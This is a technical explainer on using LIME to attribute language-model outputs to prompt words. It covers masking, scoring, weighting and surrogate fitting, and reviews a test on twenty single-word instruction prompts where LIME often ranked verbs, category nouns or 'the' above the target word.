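# LIME explanations of language-model prompts, and why they miss the word that decides the output

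## What LIME does and what a prompt explanation is meant to show

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It makes many copies of the input with different parts deleted, runs the model on each copy, and uses the results to estimate how much each part contributed to the original output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for classifiers, programs that sort documents or images into categories. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, where it gives each word of an instruction a score, called an attribution. But when an instruction tells the model to say a particular word and the model does so, LIME often gives the highest score to a different word in the instruction, such as "say" or "the".

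### Prompts, tokens and replies

A prompt is the text a person or program gives to a language model. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples of the task. "Say the word green" is a zero-shot prompt, and "green" is its target word, the word the model is supposed to output.

Before the model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, because "Krusty" splits into "Kr" and "usty" and "Krab" into "Kr" and "ab". The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5), the probability that this token comes next. After the Krusty Krab question, the most likely next token was "No", at roughly 36 percent. A language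 model can therefore be treated as a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, and the post argues that the older explanation methods should work on language models too.

A person using a chat model, however, sees the finished reply. Software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete, so the same prompt can produce a different reply on the next run. The probabilities often stay hidden. According to the same post, GPT-5 and Claude do not return them at all, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the few most likely tokens.

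LIME works on numbers. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that even when a classifier reports only a label, LIME uses the probability of that label. If a spam filter's confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.61 when the word "prize" is removed from an email, the drop is already a number. But if a chat model replies "Green" to one prompt and "Hello" to a shortened copy, whoever runs LIME has to decide how to turn the difference between the replies into a number.

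### Where LIME comes from

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. Good accuracy on test data is not enough reason to trust it, because test data often share the quirks of the training data. They proposed showing people which parts of an input drove a prediction, so that people could judge it using their own knowledge of the subject.

Suppose a classifier has labelled an online post as being about atheism. LIME deletes random selections of words from the post, typically thousands of times, and runs the classifier on each shortened copy. If the probability of "atheism" tends to drop in copies that lack a certain word, that word was supporting the label. LIME then separates the words' contributions by fitting a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier's output by adding up one number for each word still present. The surrogate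 has to be accurate mainly for copies close to the original post and may be useless for other posts. Each word's number is its LIME weight, which users read as the word's importance. LIME can do all this without access to the classifier's internals, as long as it can query the classifier many times.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94 percent of the held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier got only 57.3 percent right on a separate set of web pages about the two subjects, not much better than chance. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words from the training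 data and retrained the classifier, it got 69 percent of those pages right.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately built a bad image classifier. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in front of snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken machine-learning courses, and 10 said they trusted it. After the students also saw LIME's explanations, which marked the snow, that number fell to 3. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

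In both cases the explanation was valuable because it contradicted what a sensible person would have assumed about the classifier. An unexpected result on a prompt is therefore hard to dismiss out of hand. If LIME ranks "say" above the target word, the ranking may be wrong, or it may reveal something true about the model that a reader of the prompt would not guess.

### Who wants explanations of prompts

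People who write instructions for language models spend much of their time finding out why an instruction doesn't work. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) presents a tool that marks the parts of a prompt most relevant to the output. The developer can then edit the prompt and see whether the output changes as expected. The tool computes its relevance scores from gradients, which measure how strongly tiny numerical changes in the model's representation of each token affect the output. Computing gradients requires the model's internal parameters, and the tool works with models whose parameters anyone can download, such as Gemma and Llama 2.

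LIME suits developers who can reach a model only through a company's interface, because it doesn't need gradients. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME that deletes whole sentences from a long prompt and scores each sentence. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which proposes a repair to LIME, attributes the method's continuing popularity to its simplicity and generality.

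Researchers have a more theoretical interest in prompt explanations. Adding a phrase such as "Let's think step-by-step" to a prompt can improve a model's answers considerably, and *Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr et al., 2025) examines whether "think" or "step-by-step" contributes more to the improvement. Finally, auditors want to know whether a model's answers depend on details that should not affect them. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) examines a common form of audit, in which the auditor changes a patient's gender in a medical question and checks whether the answer changes.

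### Deleting a word and replacing a word

Everyone in this list wants to know which words are important, but "important" can mean at least two things.

In a deletion test, one removes a word and checks whether the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares a case where a factor is present with a case that lacks only that factor, and attributes any difference in the result to that factor. They count 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, including LIME.

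In a substitution test, an auditor replaces one word with another and checks whether the output changes. The gender audits use this method to test whether a model treats men and women differently. Deleting every mention of gender would instead show what the model does without that information.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues report model outputs for both kinds of edit to "Say the word green":

| Prompt | Edit | Output |
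|---|---|---|
| Say the word | "green" deleted | Hello |
| green | everything except "green" deleted | Echo |
| Say the word blue | "green" replaced | Blue |
| Say the term green | "word" replaced | Green |

The substitutions give a clear result. Replacing the target word changes the output to match, and replacing "word" with "term" makes no difference. The deletions are harder to interpret, because deleting "green" changes the output, but so does deleting the rest of the instruction. Someone who saw only the first two rows could reasonably conclude that "green" and the words before it are all needed, and would have little reason to single out "green".

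A deletion test measures what a word's presence contributes, while a substitution test measures what depends on the choice of that word over another, so neither is the correct test in general. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* similarly notes that switching a word off by swapping in an alternative, such as another place name, avoids broken sentences but changes what the scores mean.

Substitutions can be hard to interpret because models react to almost any change in wording. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, the answer changed in 14.1 percent of cases. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result alone is not good evidence of gender bias. A substitution shows little until one compares it with an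 edit that should be harmless. "Say the term green" is such an edit, and because it left the output unchanged, the switch from "Green" to "Blue" is more convincing. Replies also vary between runs of an unchanged prompt, so a careful tester would repeat each of these prompts several times.

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can measure how much each token matters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of the response given the whole prompt with its probability given every token except one, and scores that token by the logarithm of the ratio. A token that doesn't change the response's probability scores zero. This calculation is not available for the closed models that many developers and auditors use.

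### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether an explanation is wrong depends on which of two easily confused standards we apply. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be either one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because it would give the judge no reason to doubt it.

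According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), one common way to measure plausibility is to compare the words an explanation highlights with the words people pick out themselves. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can observe a large model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and models. Asking the model which word mattered doesn't solve the problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers tend to be more plausible than faithful.

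Ribeiro and colleagues set a more limited requirement, local fidelity, which means that the explanation must match how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained. They tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they already knew which words each one used. Each classifier used at most ten words of any document, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this is better evidence of faithfulness than the husky experiment, because helping people reach a correct judgment does not prove that an explanation is true to the model.

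Nobody can restrict a commercial chat model to ten known words. "Say the word green" is appealing because its decisive word seems obvious to a human reader even without that restriction. However, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human answers to test faithfulness, because people's ideas of what the model should do pull the test towards plausibility. The substitution results partly meet this objection because they come from a model, whose output changes to match when "green" is replaced with "blue". They justify the claim that the target word determines which word comes out, but not that a faithful explanation based on deletions must rank it first.

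LIME's results on these prompts seem erratic at first. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tried it with four language models, and for "Say the word green" it ranked "green" first on all four. It did less well on other prompts of the same kind. On GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, LIME's top word was "say" when the target word was "red", "repeat" when it was "mirror", "number" when it was "seven", "the" when it was "tomato", and "with" when it was "pizza".

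LIME can find a decisive word in simpler settings. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that it gives large weights to the pivotal words when the model is a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks for particular words. When LIME gives "say" more weight than "red", the estimate may be bad because it used too few copies of the prompt or because the replies varied by chance. A longer run would then put "red" on top. Alternatively, the estimate may be correct, and deleting "say" disturbs the output at least as much as deleting "red". In that case extra copies will not help, because the person who expected "red" was thinking of replacing the word, not deleting it.

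## How to build a LIME explanation for a prompt

Explaining a prompt with LIME involves splitting it into words, choosing which words to delete in each copy, rebuilding the text, running the model, scoring the replies, weighting each copy and fitting the surrogate. Ribeiro's LIME package has a default for nearly every step, but he wrote it for classifiers, and some of the defaults suit a four-word instruction badly. Two people can both run LIME correctly on "Say the word green" and get different rankings.

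### Splitting the prompt into words

LIME's default splitter cuts the text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore. It splits "Say the word green" into four words, just as splitting at spaces would. But it splits "Let's think step-by-step" into "Let", "s", "think", "step", "by" and a second "step", whereas splitting at spaces gives "Let's", "think" and "step-by-step".

The default also treats repeated words as a single unit, so LIME deletes both copies of "step" from "Let's think step-by-step" together. It never deletes the punctuation between words, which leaves "Let's think -by-". To compare the contributions of "think" and "step-by-step", it is better to split at spaces, because the default gives "step" and "by" separate weights and neither measures the whole phrase. But splitting at spaces leaves punctuation attached to words, so "green." and "green" count as different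 units.

Merging repeated words is risky in short instructions. In "Say the word word", LIME would delete both instances of "word" together, so it could not tell the category noun from the target word. According to LIME's documentation, merging should be turned off only if the classifier uses word order in some way. Language models do, so merging should be off for prompts.

You can also exclude some words from the analysis. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that adapts LIME and similar methods to models that write text and lets users exclude punctuation and very common words such as "the". This guarantees that "the" will never be ranked as the most important word, but it doesn't explain why "the" scored so highly.

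### Drawing the masks

A mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which words a copy keeps. For "Say the word green", the mask 1, 0, 1, 1 stands for "Say word green". The first copy in every LIME run is the intact prompt. For each other copy, LIME picks a number s from 1 to d, the number of distinct words in the prompt, with each value equally likely, and then deletes s words at random. By default, it makes 5,000 copies in total.

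Suppose we run LIME on "Say the word green" with 50 copies to save money. One copy is intact. Of the 49 random copies, about 12 have one word deleted, about 12 have two, and likewise for three and four. Deleting all four words always leaves a blank prompt, so about 12 of the 50 queries are identical. Each of the four prompts with one deletion comes up about three times, and each of the six prompts with two deletions about twice. There is about a 4 percent chance of never drawing a particular one-word deletion, and about a 12 percent chance of never drawing a particular two-word deletion.

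Such a short prompt doesn't need this sampling. Four words allow only 2⁴ = 16 masks, which produce the intact prompt and 15 distinct perturbations. Running all 16 prompts once covers every mask and takes less than a third of the 50 queries. If the model's replies vary, running each prompt three times takes 48 queries and spreads the repetitions evenly. The number of masks doubles with every added word, but a prompt of 12 distinct words still has only 4,096, fewer than LIME's default number of copies. If LIME ranks the wrong word first even when every mask is included, the error cannot come from an unlucky sample of masks.

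For longer prompts, one can sample only lightly edited copies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this in C-LIME, their version of LIME. It makes ten copies per unit of text and, in most of their experiments, changes at most three units at once. On a four-word prompt, these settings would give 40 copies, none of them blank.

The method that needs the fewest queries is to delete one word at a time and record how far the output score falls, which takes only four queries beyond the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues included this method as a baseline. They tested each method by removing the text it ranked highest, up to 20 percent of the input, and measuring how much the output changed. C-LIME did better than the baseline in all five combinations of model and dataset, but sometimes only slightly. It scored 14.7 against 14.1 on one set of news summaries, and 21.3 against 18.4 on the same set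 with a larger model. Deleting several words at once adds information, but single deletions already provide much of it.

### Rebuilding the text and running the model

By default, LIME deletes the chosen words and joins what remains, including the spaces. Without "word", the prompt becomes "Say the green" with two spaces before "green". With every word deleted, the prompt is three spaces. Some interfaces may reject this blank prompt, and the user then has to score it by hand.

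If the user turns off the merging of repeated words, the package replaces each missing word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. A classifier that recognizes only words from its training data would ignore this string, but a chat model processes it as part of the instruction. Given "Say the word UNKWORDZ", the model may well reply "UNKWORDZ", so the test of the target word becomes a substitution test even though the user asked for deletions. When other words are replaced, the placeholder keeps the remaining words in their original positions, but the model still receives a strange instruction.

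Other libraries have different defaults. ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, removes words by default, but users can substitute a placeholder to keep the number of tokens constant. ferret, another explanation library, masks words by default. Ribeiro's package can also delete individual occurrences of a word if the user turns off the merging of repeated words and sets the placeholder to an empty string. Knowing that someone "used LIME" is therefore not enough to know which prompts the model received.

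Each copy should go to the model with identical settings and in a new conversation, so that earlier copies cannot influence the reply. The package requires a function that takes a list of texts and returns a table of class probabilities. For a prompt, this function can run the model on each text and return two columns, with the output score in the second and one minus the score in the first. The package fits whichever column the user selects and doesn't check that the entries are real probabilities, so any of the scores below will work.

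### Turning replies into numbers

The surrogate can only be fitted to numbers, so a function has to turn the model's output into a number first. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call this function a scalarizer. The choice of scalarizer determines which aspect of the output LIME explains.

The simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the reply equals the original reply and 0 if it doesn't. It needs only the text of the replies, and anyone can check it. But the user has to decide what counts as equal. "Green", "green." and "GREEN" should presumably all count, but it's less clear whether a longer reply that contains the word should.

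Suppose we delete "Say", and the model answers "the word green" with a paragraph about the color green. A strict match, which tests whether the model carried out the instruction, scores this reply 0, so the deletion is strong evidence that "Say" matters. A loose match, which tests only whether "green" appears, scores it 1, so the deletion seems harmless. The weight LIME gives "Say" can therefore depend on a scoring rule that most readers of the explanation will never see.

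A single exact match also carries little information. If a shortened prompt produces "Green" half of the time, one run gives either 0 or 1. Averaging repeated runs estimates the probability, but the estimate improves slowly. After ten runs, the standard error is still about 0.16.

When the model's probabilities are available, MExGen can score each shortened prompt by how likely the original reply is to follow it. It takes the logarithm of each reply token's probability, given the shortened prompt and the preceding reply tokens, and averages these logarithms so that long replies do not automatically score lower than short ones. For a one-token reply, the score is that token's log-probability, as it would be for a classifier with one class per token.

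This score reflects changes that are too small to alter the reply. If deleting "the" lowers the probability of "Green" from 0.99 to 0.90, an exact-match score will usually stay the same. The logarithm also changes the relative size of large effects. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full prompt, 0.09 without one word and 0.009 without another. The two drops in probability are almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.89, but the second drop in log probability is twice as large as the first.

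When the original reply is a single word, the score can stay high even if a shortened prompt leads to a different reply. For example, "Green is a color" may start with the same token as the original reply "Green". To avoid this, one can include the special token that ends a reply in the calculation.

The greater obstacle is access, since some commercial models don't provide their probabilities and others return only the highest few. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a short list may not be enough, because deleting a word can make the original reply so unlikely that it falls off the list. After "Say the word", for example, "Green" may not be among the top candidates. The lowest probability on the list could replace the missing one, but then all large drops in probability would look about the same size, and those are the drops that should identify the decisive word.

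When only text is available, one can measure how similar each new reply is to the original. A common method is to convert both replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compute the cosine of the angle between them. BERTScore compares the texts in more detail by matching the embeddings of their individual tokens. BARTScore measures how likely a second language model would be to produce the original reply if given the new one.

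Similarity scores suit long outputs, where an exact-match score would almost always be 0. They can mislead for one-word replies. If the instruction was to say "green", the reply "Blue" is wrong, but a similarity score would probably give it partial credit because "Blue" is closer in meaning to "Green" than "Hello" is.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared explanations built on these scores for models that summarize news articles or answer questions about a passage. The log-probability explanations differed noticeably from the rest. They also did best when the researchers evaluated explanations with a different score from the one used to build them, so the researchers recommend log-probabilities wherever they are available. Among the text-only scores, BERTScore came closest to reproducing the log-probability explanations in their main comparison. Agreement between scores varied with the model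 and the task, so these results may not apply to one-word replies.

The researchers also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners and asked which better explained how the model had produced a summary. With C-LIME, 54.5 percent chose the explanation based on BERTScore and 35.2 percent the one based on log-probabilities. The researchers note that the survey measures perceptions of the explanations and not necessarily their fidelity.

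### Deciding how much each copy counts

The surrogate has to match the model near the original prompt, so LIME gives lightly edited copies more influence. It compares each mask with the mask of the intact prompt, using the cosine of the angle between them. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the resulting sample weight depends only on the number of deletions s:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

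Here ν is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls as the number of deletions rises. Its default is 0.25. The source code has a value of 25 because it multiplies distances by 100, but the result is the same. For "Say the word green" and 50 copies, the formula gives:

| Words deleted | Distinct prompts | Expected copies | Sample weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
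| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | about 12 | 0.87 | 55% |
| 2 | 6 | about 12 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 3 | 4 | about 12 | 0.14 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | about 12 | 0.0003 | 0.02% |

The blank prompts take up a quarter of the queries and have almost no effect on the result. They waste money, but under the default settings they cannot cause a wrong ranking.

The explanation depends on the bandwidth ν. At ν = 1, the blank prompt has a weight of 0.61 and, because LIME draws it so often, a large effect on the explanation. At ν = 0.1, a prompt with one word deleted has a weight of 0.41 and a prompt with two deleted has only 0.01, so LIME does little more than delete one word at a time. With a small bandwidth, LIME measures what each word contributes when the rest of the prompt is nearly complete, while with a large one it averages over many fragments of the prompt.

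Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one restaurant review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. According to ELI5's documentation, neighborhoods of different sizes can also produce opposite explanations. It is therefore worth repeating an analysis with several bandwidths, which requires no new queries if one has saved the replies.

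C-LIME replaces the formula with a rule that gives each number of deletions the same total weight, divided equally among the masks with that many deletions. If masks have at most three deletions, the intact prompt would receive a quarter of the total weight, compared with 5 percent in the table above.

### Fitting the surrogate

LIME now has a mask, an output score and a sample weight for every copy. It looks for the intercept β₀ and the word weights β₁ to β_d that make this sum as small as possible:

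Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

In this formula, yᵢ is the output score of copy i, πᵢ is its sample weight, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the copy contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The first part measures how badly the surrogate predicts the scores. The second part penalizes large weights in the surrogate, which makes this a ridge regression. LIME sets the penalty's strength λ to 1.

The penalty hardly matters with thousands of copies, which is why Mardaoui and Garreau ignore it in their analysis, but it does matter with a few dozen. Suppose a model replies "Green" exactly when the prompt contains "green". The right weights are 1 for "green" and 0 for the other three words. If the masks of 5,000 copies come out in exactly the expected proportions, LIME gives "green" a weight of 0.997. With 50 copies in the same proportions, "green" gets 0.81 and each of the others gets −0.03. Fitting each of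 the 16 possible prompts once with the default penalty lowers the weight of "green" to 0.64.

The ranking stays the same in this example, but the sizes of the weights depend on how many copies the user ran, so they aren't comparable between runs with different numbers of copies. When the user enumerates every possible copy, it is better to set the penalty to zero, as C-LIME does.

Enumeration reproduces LIME only if we also multiply each sample's weight by the probability that random sampling selects that deletion. This gives the result that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. The probability is 1/16 for each one-word or three-word deletion, 1/24 for each two-word deletion, and 1/4 for the blank prompt.

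Mardaoui and Garreau proved that such a limit exists for any bounded score. With enough copies, the weights settle around fixed values that depend on the model, the text and the settings. Their theorem is not much help in choosing a sample size, because the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of d and contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which is e¹⁶⁰ at the default bandwidth. In practice, people get stable results from far fewer copies, and for a four-word prompt one can calculate the limit directly.

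Their analysis also shows that if the output score is the sum of two scores, each word's weight is the sum of its weights for the two. Fitting one surrogate to the average scores from ten runs therefore gives the same weights as fitting a separate surrogate to each run, using the same masks, and averaging the weights.

### Reading the weights

A word's weight is positive if its presence raised the surrogate's output score and negative if it lowered it. In an example from LIME's source files, the newsgroup classifier gave one post a 0.57 probability of atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12 in favor of atheism. Without those two words, the surrogate predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the real classifier's probability fell to about that level.

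To make the same check on a prompt, one can delete the top word and compare the model's actual score with the surrogate's prediction. The package also reports the surrogate's prediction for the intact text. In the invented example with 50 copies, this prediction is 0.90 but the true score is 1, a sign that the penalty has distorted the fit.

The package sorts words by the size of their weights regardless of sign. The first word on the list may therefore be one that worked against the output. A claim that LIME picked "the" as the most important word is ambiguous unless it includes the sign of the word's weight.

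The weights are also relative to one another. For long texts and very large bandwidths, Mardaoui and Garreau found that a word's weight is roughly proportional to the average score of copies that contain it, minus a typical average for copies that contain other words. A high weight for "say" would then mean that copies with "say" reproduced the output more often than copies with the other words. When the output needs several words at once, LIME spreads the weight across them, and the weights alone do not show that the words were needed together.

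LIME also changes its method if the user requests six words or fewer. It selects them one at a time, adding whichever word most improves the fit, and then calculates weights only for the selected words. To find the top word in a short prompt, it is safer to request weights for all the words and then look at the largest.

Finally, the package reports R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. An R² close to 1 means that adding up word weights describes the model well on these copies. If R² is low, even perfectly estimated weights are a poor summary.

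### gSMILE and distances between texts

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) keeps LIME's regression but changes the output score and the sample weights. Both use Word Mover's Distance, which represents words as points in a space of meanings and calculates the least total distance that the words of one text must move to become the words of another. The output score is the distance between the original reply and the new reply. The sample weight is exp(−(δ/σ)²), where δ is the distance between the original prompt and the shortened prompt, and σ serves as the bandwidth.

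Ordinary LIME gives the same weight to a copy of the prompt without "green" as to one without "the". gSMILE gives less weight to the copy whose meaning has changed more. If "green" is the most distinctive word in the prompt, the copies without it may have the least influence on the fit, although they are the copies that show its effect. gSMILE also reverses the output score by using a distance, which grows as the output changes more. If 1 marks a word as present, an influential word will therefore have a negative weight.

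The choice of distance affects the fit. With 30 perturbations on GPT-3.5, using Word Mover's Distance for both purposes gave an R² of 0.71, while using cosine distance for both gave 0.32. Dehghani and colleagues chose Word Mover's Distance for both because of its higher R². But R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the output score, and the two combinations use different output scores, so a higher R² doesn't necessarily mean that the score better describes what the model did.

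The fit was also much worse with more perturbations. These are the R² values for the prompt "What is the meaning of life?":

| Perturbations | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Dehghani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the prediction errors mostly shrank as R² fell, and suggest 64 to 128 perturbed copies as a compromise. A simpler explanation for the higher R² at 32 copies is that a surrogate with six word weights can fit some of the noise in so few. The six-word prompt has only 63 possible deletion patterns, so the larger runs must have repeated patterns unless they also replaced words. With that many copies, the surrogate reproduced less than half of the variation for all three models, so adding up word weights only roughly described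 how they responded, even to a simple question.

gSMILE also includes a statistical test that discards perturbations whose replies do not differ significantly from the original. This is a questionable step, because an unchanged reply is good evidence that the deleted words were unnecessary. For one-word replies, the test as published has no effect. It shuffles the words of the two replies and counts how often the shuffled distance is larger than the real one, which cannot happen when each reply is a single word.

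With 60 perturbations, gSMILE took 5 to 9 percent longer than LIME. Repeating the analysis of "What is the meaning of life?" ten times gave nearly identical weights on GPT-3.5 (standard deviation 0.005) and less consistent ones on Claude 2.1 (0.033) and Llama 3.1 (0.066). The explanations were more sensitive to changes in the prompt. The researchers added one irrelevant token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the lists of important words before and after. The share of words that appeared on both lists, out of all words on either, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.

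To measure accuracy, Dehghani and colleagues marked the keywords in ten prompts, such as "meaning" and "life", and checked whether gSMILE ranked them above the other words. A randomly chosen keyword outranked a randomly chosen other word with probability 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 and 0.88 for Claude 2.1. Because people chose the keywords, these good results are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. To test faithfulness, the researchers correlated these figures with the three models' published benchmark accuracies and found a correlation of 0.994. With only three models, a high correlation can easily arise by chance, and a model's skill at exam questions has no clear bearing on whether an explanation of its output is true. The researchers did not report LIME's accuracy on the same ten prompts, so it is unknown whether the new distance makes LIME better at finding the right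 word.

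## Testing LIME on prompts where the decisive word is known

In a real prompt such as "Let's think step-by-step", nobody knows in advance which word matters most, so it is hard to tell whether LIME has found it. *Think or Step-by-Step?* avoids this problem by using 20 short instructions, each telling the model to output one particular word, number or letter. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote them to check their own method, ZIP, which replaces or removes one word at a time and measures how often the output changes. They also ran LIME on the same prompts for comparison. In September 2025 they revised the paper and retitled it *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?*, but the results of this test did not change.

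### Twenty prompts and four models

Nine of the prompts have four words, like "Type the letter X", and the longest is a nine-word question, "Can you mention the direction up in our chat?" The target word usually comes at the end, but "Nine is the number you should write" begins with it, and "Say red and then stop" has it near the middle. Any reply other than the exact target word counts as a failure.

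The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to 0.5. This lets the replies vary somewhat between runs, whereas at 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

For LIME, they treated each prompt as a classification problem with two labels, the target word and any other output. They used 50 perturbations per prompt, far fewer than LIME's default. A method succeeded on a prompt if it gave the target word the highest importance:

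| Model | LIME | ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 100% |
| Mixtral | 80% | 95% |
| Llama 2 | 55% | 90% |

ZIP did better than LIME on every model. LIME clearly beat random guessing, which would find the target word about 20 percent of the time. But the target is the last word in 13 of the 20 prompts, so always picking the last word would score 65 percent without running the model. LIME beat that score only on Mixtral.

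Even the 80 percent on Mixtral may be partly luck. LIME was right on Mixtral and wrong on GPT-3.5 Turbo for eight prompts, and the reverse happened for three. If LIME worked equally well on both models, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models, and the result is hard to predict. A better model might guess what the user wants from a fragment such as "the word tomato", which would lower the weight LIME gives to "enter". It might also answer fragments with a question or a paragraph, which would make every word look necessary.

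The closest newer evidence comes from text classifiers. *LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, compares LIME with a version that fills in the deleted words with new text. It reports ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen important word ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The new version scored 34 to 135 percent higher than LIME, depending on the task. Since no score can exceed 1, LIME scored at most 0.43 in the comparison with the 135 percent improvement, which is worse than a random ranking. So LIME can also rank words badly on longer texts and ordinary classifiers.

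### The words LIME picked instead

These are LIME's top words for half of the prompts:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say the word green | green | green | green | green |
| Print the digits 123 | print | 123 | digits | digits |
| Output the color blue | output | color | blue | blue |
| Repeat the term mirror | repeat | mirror and repeat (tie) | term | mirror |
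| Say red and then stop | say | red | red | red |
| Write the number seven | number | number | seven | number |
| Answer with the word pizza | with | with | pizza | pizza |
| Enter the word tomato | the | the | tomato | tomato |
| When you respond lead with river | river | lead | respond | river |
| Can you mention the direction up in our chat? | chat | up | chat | direction |

For every prompt, LIME found the decisive word on at least one of the four models. It found the word on all four models for four prompts: "Say the word green", "Type the letter X", "Type purple in your response now" and "Begin by writing hello and then finish". Testing LIME only on "Say the word green" would therefore reveal none of its misses.

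Across the 80 combinations of prompt and model, LIME missed the target word 30 times. In nine of these cases it picked a command verb or another main verb, such as "print" or "respond". In 11 it picked a category noun, such as "number", "digits" or "value". The other ten picks were "the" (three times), "with" and "chat" (twice each), "no", "should" and "here".

Gohari Sadr and colleagues give "print", "output" and "say" as typical errors. This fits GPT-4o mini, where four of the eight misses were verbs and only one was a category noun. But on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, category nouns were the most common error, with four of the nine misses on each.

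Twelve of the prompts put a category noun directly before the target, as in "the word tomato". LIME found the target in 54 percent of its attempts on these prompts and in 75 percent on the other eight. In half of its misses on the 12 prompts, LIME identified the category noun instead. These prompts are mostly shorter than the others, which should if anything have made the target easier to find, because there are fewer other words to choose from. The category noun therefore seems to draw weight away from the target, although with so few prompts the difference could also come from other details of their wording.

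Some of the misses are easier to defend than others. On Llama 2, LIME's top word for "Print carrot with no additional text" was "no". Deleting it leaves "Print carrot with additional text", which reverses the instruction, so a model that follows the prompt will no longer reply with "carrot" alone. It is much harder to justify "the" as the most important word in "Enter the word tomato".

Yet LIME picked "the" for that prompt on both OpenAI models. It missed 11 prompts on more than one model, and for seven of these it chose the same wrong word on at least two models. A four-word prompt has only three wrong words, so we would expect some matches by chance, about four if each miss had landed on a random wrong word. The higher count might mean that the models respond to deletions in similar ways. The researchers may also have used the same random seed throughout, in which case every model received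 the same 50 copies of a prompt, and an unlucky sample could have caused the same mistake on several models.

### How far to trust the scores

The published accuracies count a tie as a success. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, ZIP gave "print" and "carrot" the same score, and this counts as finding "carrot". Over all four models, ZIP succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts and LIME in 50, but five of ZIP's successes and one of LIME's were ties. Counting ties as failures lowers ZIP to 70 and LIME to 49, and lowers ZIP's perfect score on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 17 out of 20. ZIP is more prone to ties because its score on these prompts is the percentage of edits that break the output, and two words can easily both reach 100. LIME's scores are regression weights, which are rarely exactly equal.

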